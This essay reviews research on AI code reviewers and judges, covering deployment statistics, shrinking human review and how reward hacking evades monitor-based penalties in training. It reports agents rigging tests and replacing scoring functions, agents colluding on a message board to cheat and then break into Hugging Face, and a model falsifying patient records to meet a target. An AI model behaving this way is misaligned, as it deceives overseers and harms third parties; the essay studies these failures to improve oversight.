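So far the reviewer's verdict has mostly been advice to a person. Some companies now let it help decide whether code goes into their products, and some developers use it to decide which behaviour training reinforces. A shortcut the reviewer misses when approving code reaches users, and if it misses one during training, the model may learn to take that shortcut more often. The evidence on approval concerns ordinary bugs rather than shortcuts, but some of the training experiments involved real shortcuts, mostly rigged tests.

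### AI code review at OpenAI and Anthropic

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which someone else reads before merging it into the shared code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer reads every pull request at OpenAI and that, by October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex. When Codex wrote the change, this is close to fresh-instance review, except that the reviewer has had extra training for the job and can search the whole project and run code.

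The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code. For pull requests written by people, 53% of comments lead to a change. These percentages only approximate precision, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. They don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many problems remain in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that got no comment.

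OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. In the earlier example, where shortcuts were so rare that only 5% of flags were correct, a reviewer following this rule would not comment, but it should if each missed shortcut wasted a full working day. A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs may therefore be poorly suited to catching rare shortcuts that waste much more time, although users can change how readily it comments through its instructions.

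Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar system, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to verify what they find and rank the results by severity. The share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced it. The agents reported problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and 31% of changes of under 50 lines.

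Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings from Anthropic's reviewer as incorrect. This figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, because an engineer can ignore a finding without marking it as wrong. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the reviewed code Claude wrote. The reviewer can't approve a pull request, so a person still makes that decision.

Neither company gives a separate figure for rigged tests, invented results or undisclosed omissions.

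### People read less of the code

A person's approval is a safeguard only if that person reads the work. Anthropic built its reviewer because code output per engineer had tripled in a year and people were only skimming many pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the same problem at a mid-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, the company had nearly reached that goal, and about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

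| Share of pull requests with… | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. If the table's earlier figures describe the same period, then 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review at the start, and by the end those 100 had become 310, of which 99 had none. The number with a written human comment still rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more but falling further behind. Towards the end, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

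He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures depend on someone noticing a fault. An engineer will probably undo a change that crashes the program, whereas a test that no longer checks anything can go unnoticed for years.

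Other companies show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported both fatigue and skipped reviews. The paper also quotes the company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

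OpenAI also lets a reviewer decide whether Codex may take risky actions. With this reviewer, Codex stops to ask a person about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees. Most of those requests are mundane, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that the reviewer is lenient.

### When an agent keeps whatever scores well

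Approval can also shape an agent's later work, even if nobody retrains the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrite a set of instructions and keep the versions that score better. On 47 contract-analysis cases, runs that had found an exploit reported a perfect score, but the same instructions scored 68.1% (32 of 47) in a clean environment where the agent had no tools. In a separate example, the process found a version that the judge preferred although the change added nothing of substance.

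The judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases its designers had used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. A developer who lets a reviewer approve changes automatically therefore needs to test it on cases its designers didn't use.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times and a program scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A developer can penalize the attempts a reviewer flags by lowering their scores, or filter them out so they don't affect the weights.

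*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty of this kind. A model judge examined coding submissions that had passed the tests, and any it classed as successful hacks got zero reward. As further safeguards, the developers ran the tests in a separate environment and removed files that could reveal the answer.

Whether a penalty works depends partly on what the honest alternative pays. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point. A shortcut always passes, while an honest attempt passes with probability s. The reviewer checks everything that passes, with recall R and false-positive rate F, and each flag costs λ points. The average rewards are

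shortcut: 1 − λR

honest attempt: s(1 − λF)

If a flag cancels the whole reward (λ = 1), F is 10%, and the model solves 35% of the problems honestly, an honest attempt earns 0.315 points on average. The reviewer then has to catch more than 68.5% of shortcuts for them to earn less on average. If the model could solve 70% of the problems honestly, the reviewer would have to catch more than 37%.

But a reviewer catches some kinds of shortcut more often than others. Suppose it catches 90% of conspicuous shortcuts and 40% of subtle ones, and nine out of ten shortcuts are conspicuous at first. Its overall recall is then 85%, which looks high enough. A conspicuous shortcut earns 0.1 points on average, less than honest work, so training makes it rarer. A subtle shortcut earns 0.6, so training makes it more common whenever the model tries it. As subtle shortcuts make up a larger share of the total,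 the reviewer's recall falls towards 40%, even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

This can happen even if the model doesn't know there is a reviewer, but it isn't inevitable. If the model rarely stumbles on the subtle shortcut, or gets good at honest work first, the same reviewer may teach it to stop cheating.

### What happened in practice

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested both uses of the verdict with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They also cite an early finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that penalising a model when its written reasoning revealed reward hacking could make that reasoning less revealing without stopping the hacking.

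In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B trained on programming problems with a scoring flaw that let the model replace the function that tested its own code. Nobody told the model about the flaw, but without a reviewer it learned to replace the function in every run on the standard problems.

An earlier round of the project, with only three runs for each method, had looked promising. A penalty based on perfect labels almost eliminated the cheating. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, judged correctly only about half the time during training, flagging most of the cheating but also a lot of honest work. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection. Penalties worked better than filtering, and with Haiku as the filter, the model learned to cheat in two of the three runs. The less accurate the reviewer, the worse the model tended to be at programming afterwards, probably because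 training also discouraged honest solutions.

The follow-up used ten runs for each method and was less encouraging. Most runs with a simple penalty based on a much larger Qwen model's verdicts still ended in cheating. The Qwen judge's cut-off allowed only 5% false alarms on a test set, so it may have caught less cheating than Haiku did. The runs also lasted twice as long, which gave the model more time to find cheats the judge missed.

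Wong and colleagues tested whether inaccuracy alone was to blame by reversing some perfect labels at random. These artificial reviewers did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy. Wong and colleagues calculate that with 90% of labels correct, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. A real reviewer's mistakes are predictable, so the model can learn to produce work the reviewer misjudges, which it can't do when the mistakes are random.

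The model's new habits also misled reviewers that weren't used in its training. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the accuracy of the reviewer used in training fell by 43%, and that of three reviewers from other developers fell by 30% to 34%. The size of the fall is uncertain with so few runs, but a developer can't assume that a different model, brought in after training, will spot what the first reviewer missed.

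More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had performed similarly beforehand. Easier problems reduced cheating, as the calculation above would predict. Without a reviewer, 60% of runs learned to cheat on the easiest set and 100% on the hardest. In a separate medical task, the model could earn credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A better judge with a stricter cut-off, together with easier questions, reduced such agreement to the level of a model trained without that incentive. These results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning, on tasks whose flaws the researchers already knew.

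Reasoning before the verdict helped one judge in these experiments and hurt another. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a large benefit from reasoning on open-ended questions. Models trained against judges that didn't reason became severe reward hackers, while those trained against reasoning judges also scored well with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. But gpt-oss-120b is also a language model, and Wong and colleagues measured falls in accuracy that show separate judges can be fooled together.

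OpenAI uses different reviewers for training and for its users. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a reviewer used in training can raise many false alarms and still be useful, and it can have extra information about the task, whereas users need a reviewer that is usually right. Using separate reviewers also keeps the coding model from being trained against the exact reviewer that users rely on, though reviewers built on the same model may have similar weaknesses.

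### Training only on honest work

Filtering has another problem even if every verdict is correct. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one wrong test and told it to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one. They discarded every solution with such a special case and checked the rest. They then trained the model on these honest solutions, with the instruction about passing the tests removed from the prompts.

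The model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. It cheated less when the researchers left the instruction in place during training.

They think the cause is the reasoning that came with the honest solutions. Half of that reasoning mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them, even though the code that followed was correct. With the instruction gone, training taught the model to think about passing the tests without being told to, and it sometimes acted on the thought. A filter that checked only the finished code would have approved all of these solutions.

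Part of the effect could also come from patterns in the text that only GPT-4o-mini picks up. But other OpenAI models trained on the same solutions also cheated more after training with the instruction removed than with it left in. GPT-4.1 already cheated a lot, and its rate fell in both cases, but it fell less with the instruction removed. The training set was small, and the researchers doubt that this effect explains cheating in today's leading models. They hadn't tried training on the code alone, which would show how much the reasoning matters.

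### Does the reviewer's standard change too?

If the reviewer is a separate model with fixed weights, training can change only the work. If the worker and the reviewer share weights that are still changing, training can change the verdicts too. In the notation used earlier, the average reward on task x is

Σ P_θ(y | x) · V_θ(y)

where V_θ(y) is the reviewer's score for output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. The model can increase the total by producing better outputs or by giving higher scores to the outputs it already produces.

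In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model on instruction-following tasks, such as writing exactly three bullet points without using a certain word. The model judged its own answers against a checklist, and its reward was the share of items it judged satisfied. When training reinforced both the answers and the judgements without any safeguard, accuracy on a separate test with fixed rules fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. The reviewer ended up approving nearly every item, which they call "always-yes collapse". They counteracted it by also training the reviewer on labelled examples and penalising it for approving too readily.

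Freezing the reviewer prevents this, but the work can still become more misleading. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B to prefer school-mathematics answers that it had judged correct. Zhou prevented the model from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

To see whether the judge had become more lenient, Zhou showed the new answers to a copy of the model saved before training. On a smaller sample, this copy approved 89% of the wrong answers, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training. Its standards couldn't have changed, so at least part of the increase came from changes in the answers. Even when Zhou required models from three developers to all approve an answer, 55% of the wrong answers got through.

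The errors were wrong sums rather than shortcuts, and the problem was much smaller when the model could reason. A judge's approval rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of answers the model gets wrong, so the gap can reach 80 percentage points at 20% accuracy but only 16 at 84%.

Zhou found that a reviewer approved 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. In the invoice example, a reviewer could work out the correct totals for a few new invoices before looking at what the function returns. This is harder for a research report or a design, where there is no single right answer to compare.

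Using the same model in both roles can work. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a small Qwen model that judged its own answers to medical and scientific questions improved nearly as much as it did with much larger judges.

Developers often reward coding agents for passing tests without training the verdicts those agents give as reviewers. The verdicts could still become more lenient, as Lu and colleagues found with honest mistakes in Qwen models. The evidence on shortcuts is indirect and mixed.

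*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on bad material, including wrong trivia answers and insecure code. The original models rated their own misalignment at 0.04 on average, while the trivia models rated theirs at 0.90 and the code models at 0.39. The trained models had learned to behave badly without learning to describe themselves as good, but rating oneself as harmful is a different task from spotting a rigged test in code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used more relevant training data, with 6,000 examples of code that changed, skipped or hard-coded its way past tests. However, its further tests of GPT-4o measured deception and sabotage of oversight, not whether the model still condemned such code.

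OpenAI has reason to watch for this drift, since Codex and its reviewer improve together from the same base. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to get past its own checks. They compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in code written by Codex and by people, and so far consider it similarly effective on both. This comparison could miss the problem. If the reviewer stopped objecting to a shortcut that Codex often takes, it would make fewer comments on Codex's code, and developers could still accept the remaining comments at the same rate.

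In a separate test on known bugs, as the reviewer got less time to think, its recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. That could be an early sign of shared blind spots, or the bugs in AI-written code may simply be harder to find.

A more direct test would compare copies of a model saved before and after it learned to take shortcuts. Both copies would review the same mix of shortcuts and honest solutions, in new conversations and with a neutral question. If the later copy approved more shortcuts but no more ordinary mistakes, it would have become more lenient toward shortcuts in particular. If it approved more of everything, it would have become more lenient in general, as Dash and colleagues' model did. None of the training experiments above made this comparison for shortcuts.

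## What does disagreement between copies show about a model's judgement?

One disagreement between two copies of a model shows very little about its judgement, because each copy's answer depends partly on chance. If the copies that do the work and the copies that review it still differ after many repeats, the role affects the answer. Even then, it is unclear whether the model knows that its shortcut is wrong.

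### Chance or role?

Suppose a fresh reviewer has a 90% chance of rejecting the line that returns 118.40. Two such reviewers will disagree 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), even though they have the same weights and instructions and review the same code.

Now suppose that a worker, asked about the line in its own conversation, has a 50% chance of rejecting it. A worker and a fresh reviewer will disagree half the time, but so will two workers. Counting disagreements therefore doesn't show that the role matters. Comparing the rejection rates in the two roles does, and measuring those rates requires repeated answers in each role.

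Reblitz-Richardson describes an experiment by Strakhov and Claude (2025) that lacked these repeats. Nine models faced dilemmas about AI ethics, once as the agent that had to act and once as an outside judge, and their choices differed between the two roles in 47.6% of 351 pairs. A model that picked between two options at random would differ from itself half the time. With only one answer per role, nobody can tell how much of the 47.6% is due to chance.

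In his own experiment, described earlier, Reblitz-Richardson had each model act 32 times in every situation and judge it several times. He dropped situations in which the model's verdict was unstable. In a separate run, he ordered each model to take the wrong option, to check that the test could detect a gap between its actions and its verdicts. OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 still showed a gap after these checks. The test detected none in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-OSS-20B (answering without reasoning). So some models consistently act differently from how they judge, at least when they choose from a short list of options. The test did not involve shortcuts in real work.

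### What voting can repair

A user can reduce the effect of chance by asking several fresh reviewers and following the majority. If each reviewer independently catches a shortcut with probability r, a majority of three catches it with probability

r³ + 3r²(1 − r)

If three copies each catch a shortcut 80% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote catches it 89.6% of the time. But an average recall of 80% can come from different patterns of hits and misses, and voting doesn't help with all of them.

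| How a recall of 80% arises | Two reviewers disagree | Majority of three catches | At least one of three catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shortcut has an 80% chance of being caught | 32% | 89.6% | 99.2% |
| Reviewers always catch 60% of shortcuts and catch the rest half the time | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| Reviewers always catch 80% of shortcuts and never catch the rest | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Voting can't catch a shortcut that every copy misses. It also doesn't help with a shortcut that each copy catches half the time, because a majority of three catches it half the time too. If each copy catches it less than half the time, a majority catches it even less often. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 caught as few as 42% of the shortcuts in large projects. If its misses were random, a majority of three would catch only 38%.

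Acting on any single flag catches more shortcuts than requiring a majority, but it raises more false alarms. If each of three reviewers wrongly flags 10% of sound jobs, independently of the others, 27.1% of sound jobs will get at least one flag and 2.8% will get two or more. If every copy wrongly flags the same jobs, the false alarm rate is 10% under either rule.

### How often does one model repeat its verdict?

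What disagreement between copies shows about a model's judgement varies widely with the task. In the study closest to shortcuts, by Deshpande and colleagues, repeated runs agreed 90.1% of the time on invented transcripts. The studies below asked models to compare answers, score work or find security holes, so they apply to shortcuts only by analogy.

How often copies disagree depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each piece of text. At zero it picks the most likely one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at zero, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. Even at zero, small differences in how the servers process a request can change the output.

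In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models scored each answer three times. Llama-3-8B gave the same score every time for 97.3% of answers and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that its most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times for only 61.3% of a set of harder comparisons.

Code reviews can be even less stable. *VeeReview* (2026) had an open model score 19 agent-written pull requests three times each under identical conditions. Only five got the same overall score all three times, though the sample is tiny. The model's verdicts on individual parts of the review changed in 26% to 39% of reruns, while the verdict on a part decided by a fixed rule never changed.

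An average can hide which cases are unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose between the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the model's own majority, but the median was only 4% to 6%. The models were almost perfectly stable on many questions and nearly evenly split on a few. This resembles the table's middle case, where voting helps least.

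Yagubyan estimates that matching the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time takes a majority vote over 11 trials. That is a lot of trials for a user who wants a quick check, and matching the model's own majority doesn't make the verdict right. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so a blatant shortcut would probably produce steadier verdicts. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the flips may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

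The clearest evidence on mistakes that recur across runs comes from *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* by Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026). They had five configurations of Claude search ten small programs for security holes, five times each, and compared the findings with those of Snyk's own scanning tool. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched the tool's, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 that didn't match appeared only once.

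A finding that recurs across runs is more likely to match the results of the answer key, a tool sold by Snyk, but repetition doesn't prove it right. All 25 runs on one program reported an attack through its database, although the program had no working database and only printed the commands. On the largest program, one version of Claude Opus 4.6 missed every instance of one kind of security hole in all five runs. Taking a vote across more runs would not correct either mistake. The answer key was also incomplete. All 25 runs on the largest program reported a hole that the tool had missed and that the researchers think is probably real.

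Norman and colleagues found a different consistent fault among their 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B repeated their verdicts very reliably but often favoured an answer because of its position. Qwen 3 8B chose the favoured position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair judge. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no such bias. Similarly, the more consistent model in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* agreed less with people. Ten copies that all reject a piece of work may therefore be repeating the same error.

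### What happened in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI had also unintentionally given many of them tasks that couldn't be solved in the permitted way, and the agents worked together on ways to cheat the test's scoring program. The attack grew out of their work on these shortcuts.

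METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents in the attack were not all copies of one model. About 95% ran on an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Greenblatt's short summary for Redwood (2026), which has the same title, gives the same share for Sol.

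The other 500 or so agents did not all refuse to join the attack. Some had finished their runs before it began. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined, so at most about 53 of the agents that stayed out had been there that long.

METR describes one agent that declined, concluding that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should stay away. A second agent kept using stolen access but held back from an action that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines, because it saw "huge ethical risks". A third had helped the attack in its early stages but vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

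These agents disagreed about what was acceptable, but this doesn't show how much copies of one model vary by chance. They had different tasks and had read different messages, and METR does not identify the model behind each decision. The agents also were not independent. METR had a model sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classed 25 as following an assignment from another agent and 21 as wanting to help their peers. A high rate of joining could reflect a shared disposition, the influence of the board or both.

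Researchers could test this more cleanly by rerunning the agent that declined, with exactly the same messages in its context, and counting how often it declined again. They could also show the record of the attack to fresh copies of the internal model and ask for a verdict. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted access to it.

METR's conclusions depend heavily on an AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the transcripts were too long for people to read. The investigators used Sol to search and summarise them, and the count of 700 comes from one of its searches. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a harmful code change a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, another Sol agent suggested that the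 first had overstated how serious the behaviour was.

METR didn't catch Sol lying, but couldn't rule it out, since copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. The single refusal is also just one the investigation happened to find, and there may have been others.

### Does the model know better?

One explanation for the difference between workers and reviewers is that the model knows a shortcut is wrong and takes it anyway. The best evidence comes from agents that objected before or while they acted. METR's investigators found that many agents in the Hugging Face incident recognised they were exceeding their task. One gave this reason for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." o3's disavowals of its own plan to cheat also fit this explanation.

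*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) provides more systematic evidence from 12 models, each given 40 workplace scenarios in which an honest agent would miss a target. In one, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 declared, with no evidence, that 25 other patients' test results were probably data-entry errors and overwrote them with results that met the trial's limit.

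Across the scenarios, the share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. When the researchers later asked models to judge their own runs, the models often called them unethical. This resembles a user showing a new instance a shortcut, since falsifying records to meet a target is a shortcut. But the verdicts are evidence of knowledge only if they also distinguish these runs from honest ones.

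The main difficulty with this reading is deciding what "knows" means. A model may recognise that its developer would object without breaking any standard of its own. A later verdict also shows only that the model can produce the objection when asked, not that it considered the objection while working. The agents in the Hugging Face incident raised objections at the time, but METR found that these rarely changed what they did. If objections rarely affect behaviour, it is hard to say why they represent the model's real view any more than the behaviour does.

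### Or does it have no single standard?

That doubt leads to a second interpretation, in which the model has no overall view of the shortcut. It has learned how a worker under pressure acts and how a critical reviewer talks, and the two need not agree. The earlier explanations for the generation-evaluation gap are compatible with this interpretation.

This reading is supported by evidence that changes that shouldn't matter can alter a model's verdict. In Khullar and colleagues' office simulation, Claude Opus 4 could give the same document leak the highest risk rating in a new conversation and the lowest when the leak appeared as its own action. Yagubyan found that paraphrasing the prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Each majority was taken over 20 trials, so sampling is less likely to explain the changes, although it could still change the result in a close case.

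Wording can affect the worker too, though the evidence is weaker. Li and colleagues wrote each of their scenarios in two versions, one that told the agent to reach the target and another that only described how much depended on it. With the direct instruction, gpt-oss-120b committed violations in 18 of 40 runs, compared with 11 of 40 without it. GPT-5.5 did the opposite, committing violations in 7 runs with the instruction and 10 without it. With so few runs, chance could explain much of these differences.

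The strongest objection to the idea that a model has only separate habits for separate roles is that some judgements barely change. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 condemned 59 of 60 runs by its own copies on each of two tasks, and three of the five models in Reblitz-Richardson's comparison showed no detectable gap between how they acted and how they judged. A model with only separate habits could still behave consistently if training had made those habits similar. But then the idea is compatible with any result, so to be useful it has to predict which changes of role or wording will alter the verdict.

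### Or is the reviewer guessing what the asker wants?

A third possibility is that the reviewer objects because the question suggests it should. People rarely open a new conversation to ask whether code is fit to use unless they doubt it, and the model may have learned to give the objections they expect. Greenblatt saw something like this when he asked for a review of work with no known issue and the model kept asking which issue he had in mind.

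*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) supports this reading indirectly. It found that models tend to reject code that meets its requirements, and it warns that small changes to the prompt can change how readily they reject code. A reviewer that readily rejects code will reject many shortcuts without recognising them as shortcuts. However, an over-strict reviewer may have misunderstood the requirements, so false alarms alone don't prove that it is trying to please anyone.

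A reviewer that tells shortcuts from sound work under the same instructions can't only be guessing. In Gabor and colleagues' study, GPT-5 caught 10 of 12 known shortcuts and wrongly flagged only 3 of 296 other solutions. A reviewer that responded only to the question would have flagged both groups at about the same rate. The question could quite plausibly still influence how much evidence the reviewer needs before it objects.

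On current evidence, pure guessing is the least likely of the three explanations, at least for obvious shortcuts. The other two are harder to tell apart, because under both a model would condemn a shortcut in one conversation and take it in another.

### How an experiment could separate them

Researchers could start with 100 shortcuts that a model took without prompting and 100 sound solutions by the same model to the same tasks. People would confirm the labels by running the code and reading the full records. The sound solutions should include some that look suspicious, such as a legitimate table of fixed tax rates in the invoice function, so that a reviewer couldn't succeed by rejecting every hard-coded number.

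Fresh instances would then judge each piece of work 20 times in every condition. The researchers would vary three things:

- **Role:** the instance either holds the job and must decide whether to submit the work, or reviews it from outside.
- **Question:** the prompt asks whether the work is ready to use, asks the instance to confirm that it works, or asks whether it cheats.
- **Stated author:** the prompt attributes the work to the instance itself, another model or a person.

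Researchers can give a worker a draft it didn't write, so they can vary the role separately from who wrote the draft. The worker and reviewer should receive the same request, test results and history of failed attempts. Otherwise, a difference between them might only reflect what each could see.

Each worker must give a verdict on the draft and decide whether to submit it. Asking for the verdict first could change the decision. The researchers can avoid this by copying the conversation before asking either question, then asking for the verdict in one copy and the decision in the other.

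With two roles, three questions and three stated authors, the verdicts would take 72,000 reviews and the workers' decisions another 12,000. This number is manageable, since Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements in five weeks. However, reading an agent's whole history is more work than comparing two short answers.

The three readings predict different results:

| If… | Verdicts in the two roles | Worker's decision | Effect of changing the question or author | Sound work |
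|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model knows better | Both reject the shortcut | Submits it anyway | Small | Usually accepted |
| it has no single standard | Worker approves, reviewer rejects | Follows the worker's verdict | Can be large | Depends on role and wording |
| the reviewer is guessing | Similar when the question is the same | Tells the researchers little | Large when the wording hints at an answer | Rejected about as often as shortcuts |

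Interpreting the effect of the question requires the reviewer's results on sound work as well as on shortcuts. Suppose that asking about cheating, instead of whether the work is ready, raises the share of shortcuts flagged from 50% to 80% and the share of sound work flagged from 5% to 20%. The reviewer now objects more often to both, but it still flags shortcuts more often than sound work. If it flagged 80% of both, its verdicts would not help distinguish them.

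The 20 repeats would show which shortcuts the copies always miss and which they catch only sometimes. The researchers should also follow Reblitz-Richardson in including a condition that is sure to produce a difference, such as instructing some reviewers to approve everything. If the test failed to detect that difference, finding no effect of the role would be only weak evidence that the role has none.

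The experiment would measure what the model writes and chooses, so it couldn't settle whether a model that rejects its own shortcut but submits it anyway knows better in the way a person would. The results may also vary with the kind of shortcut. A model could have a firm standard against hard-coded answers but none against skipping a difficult part of the work, and an average over both would hide the difference.
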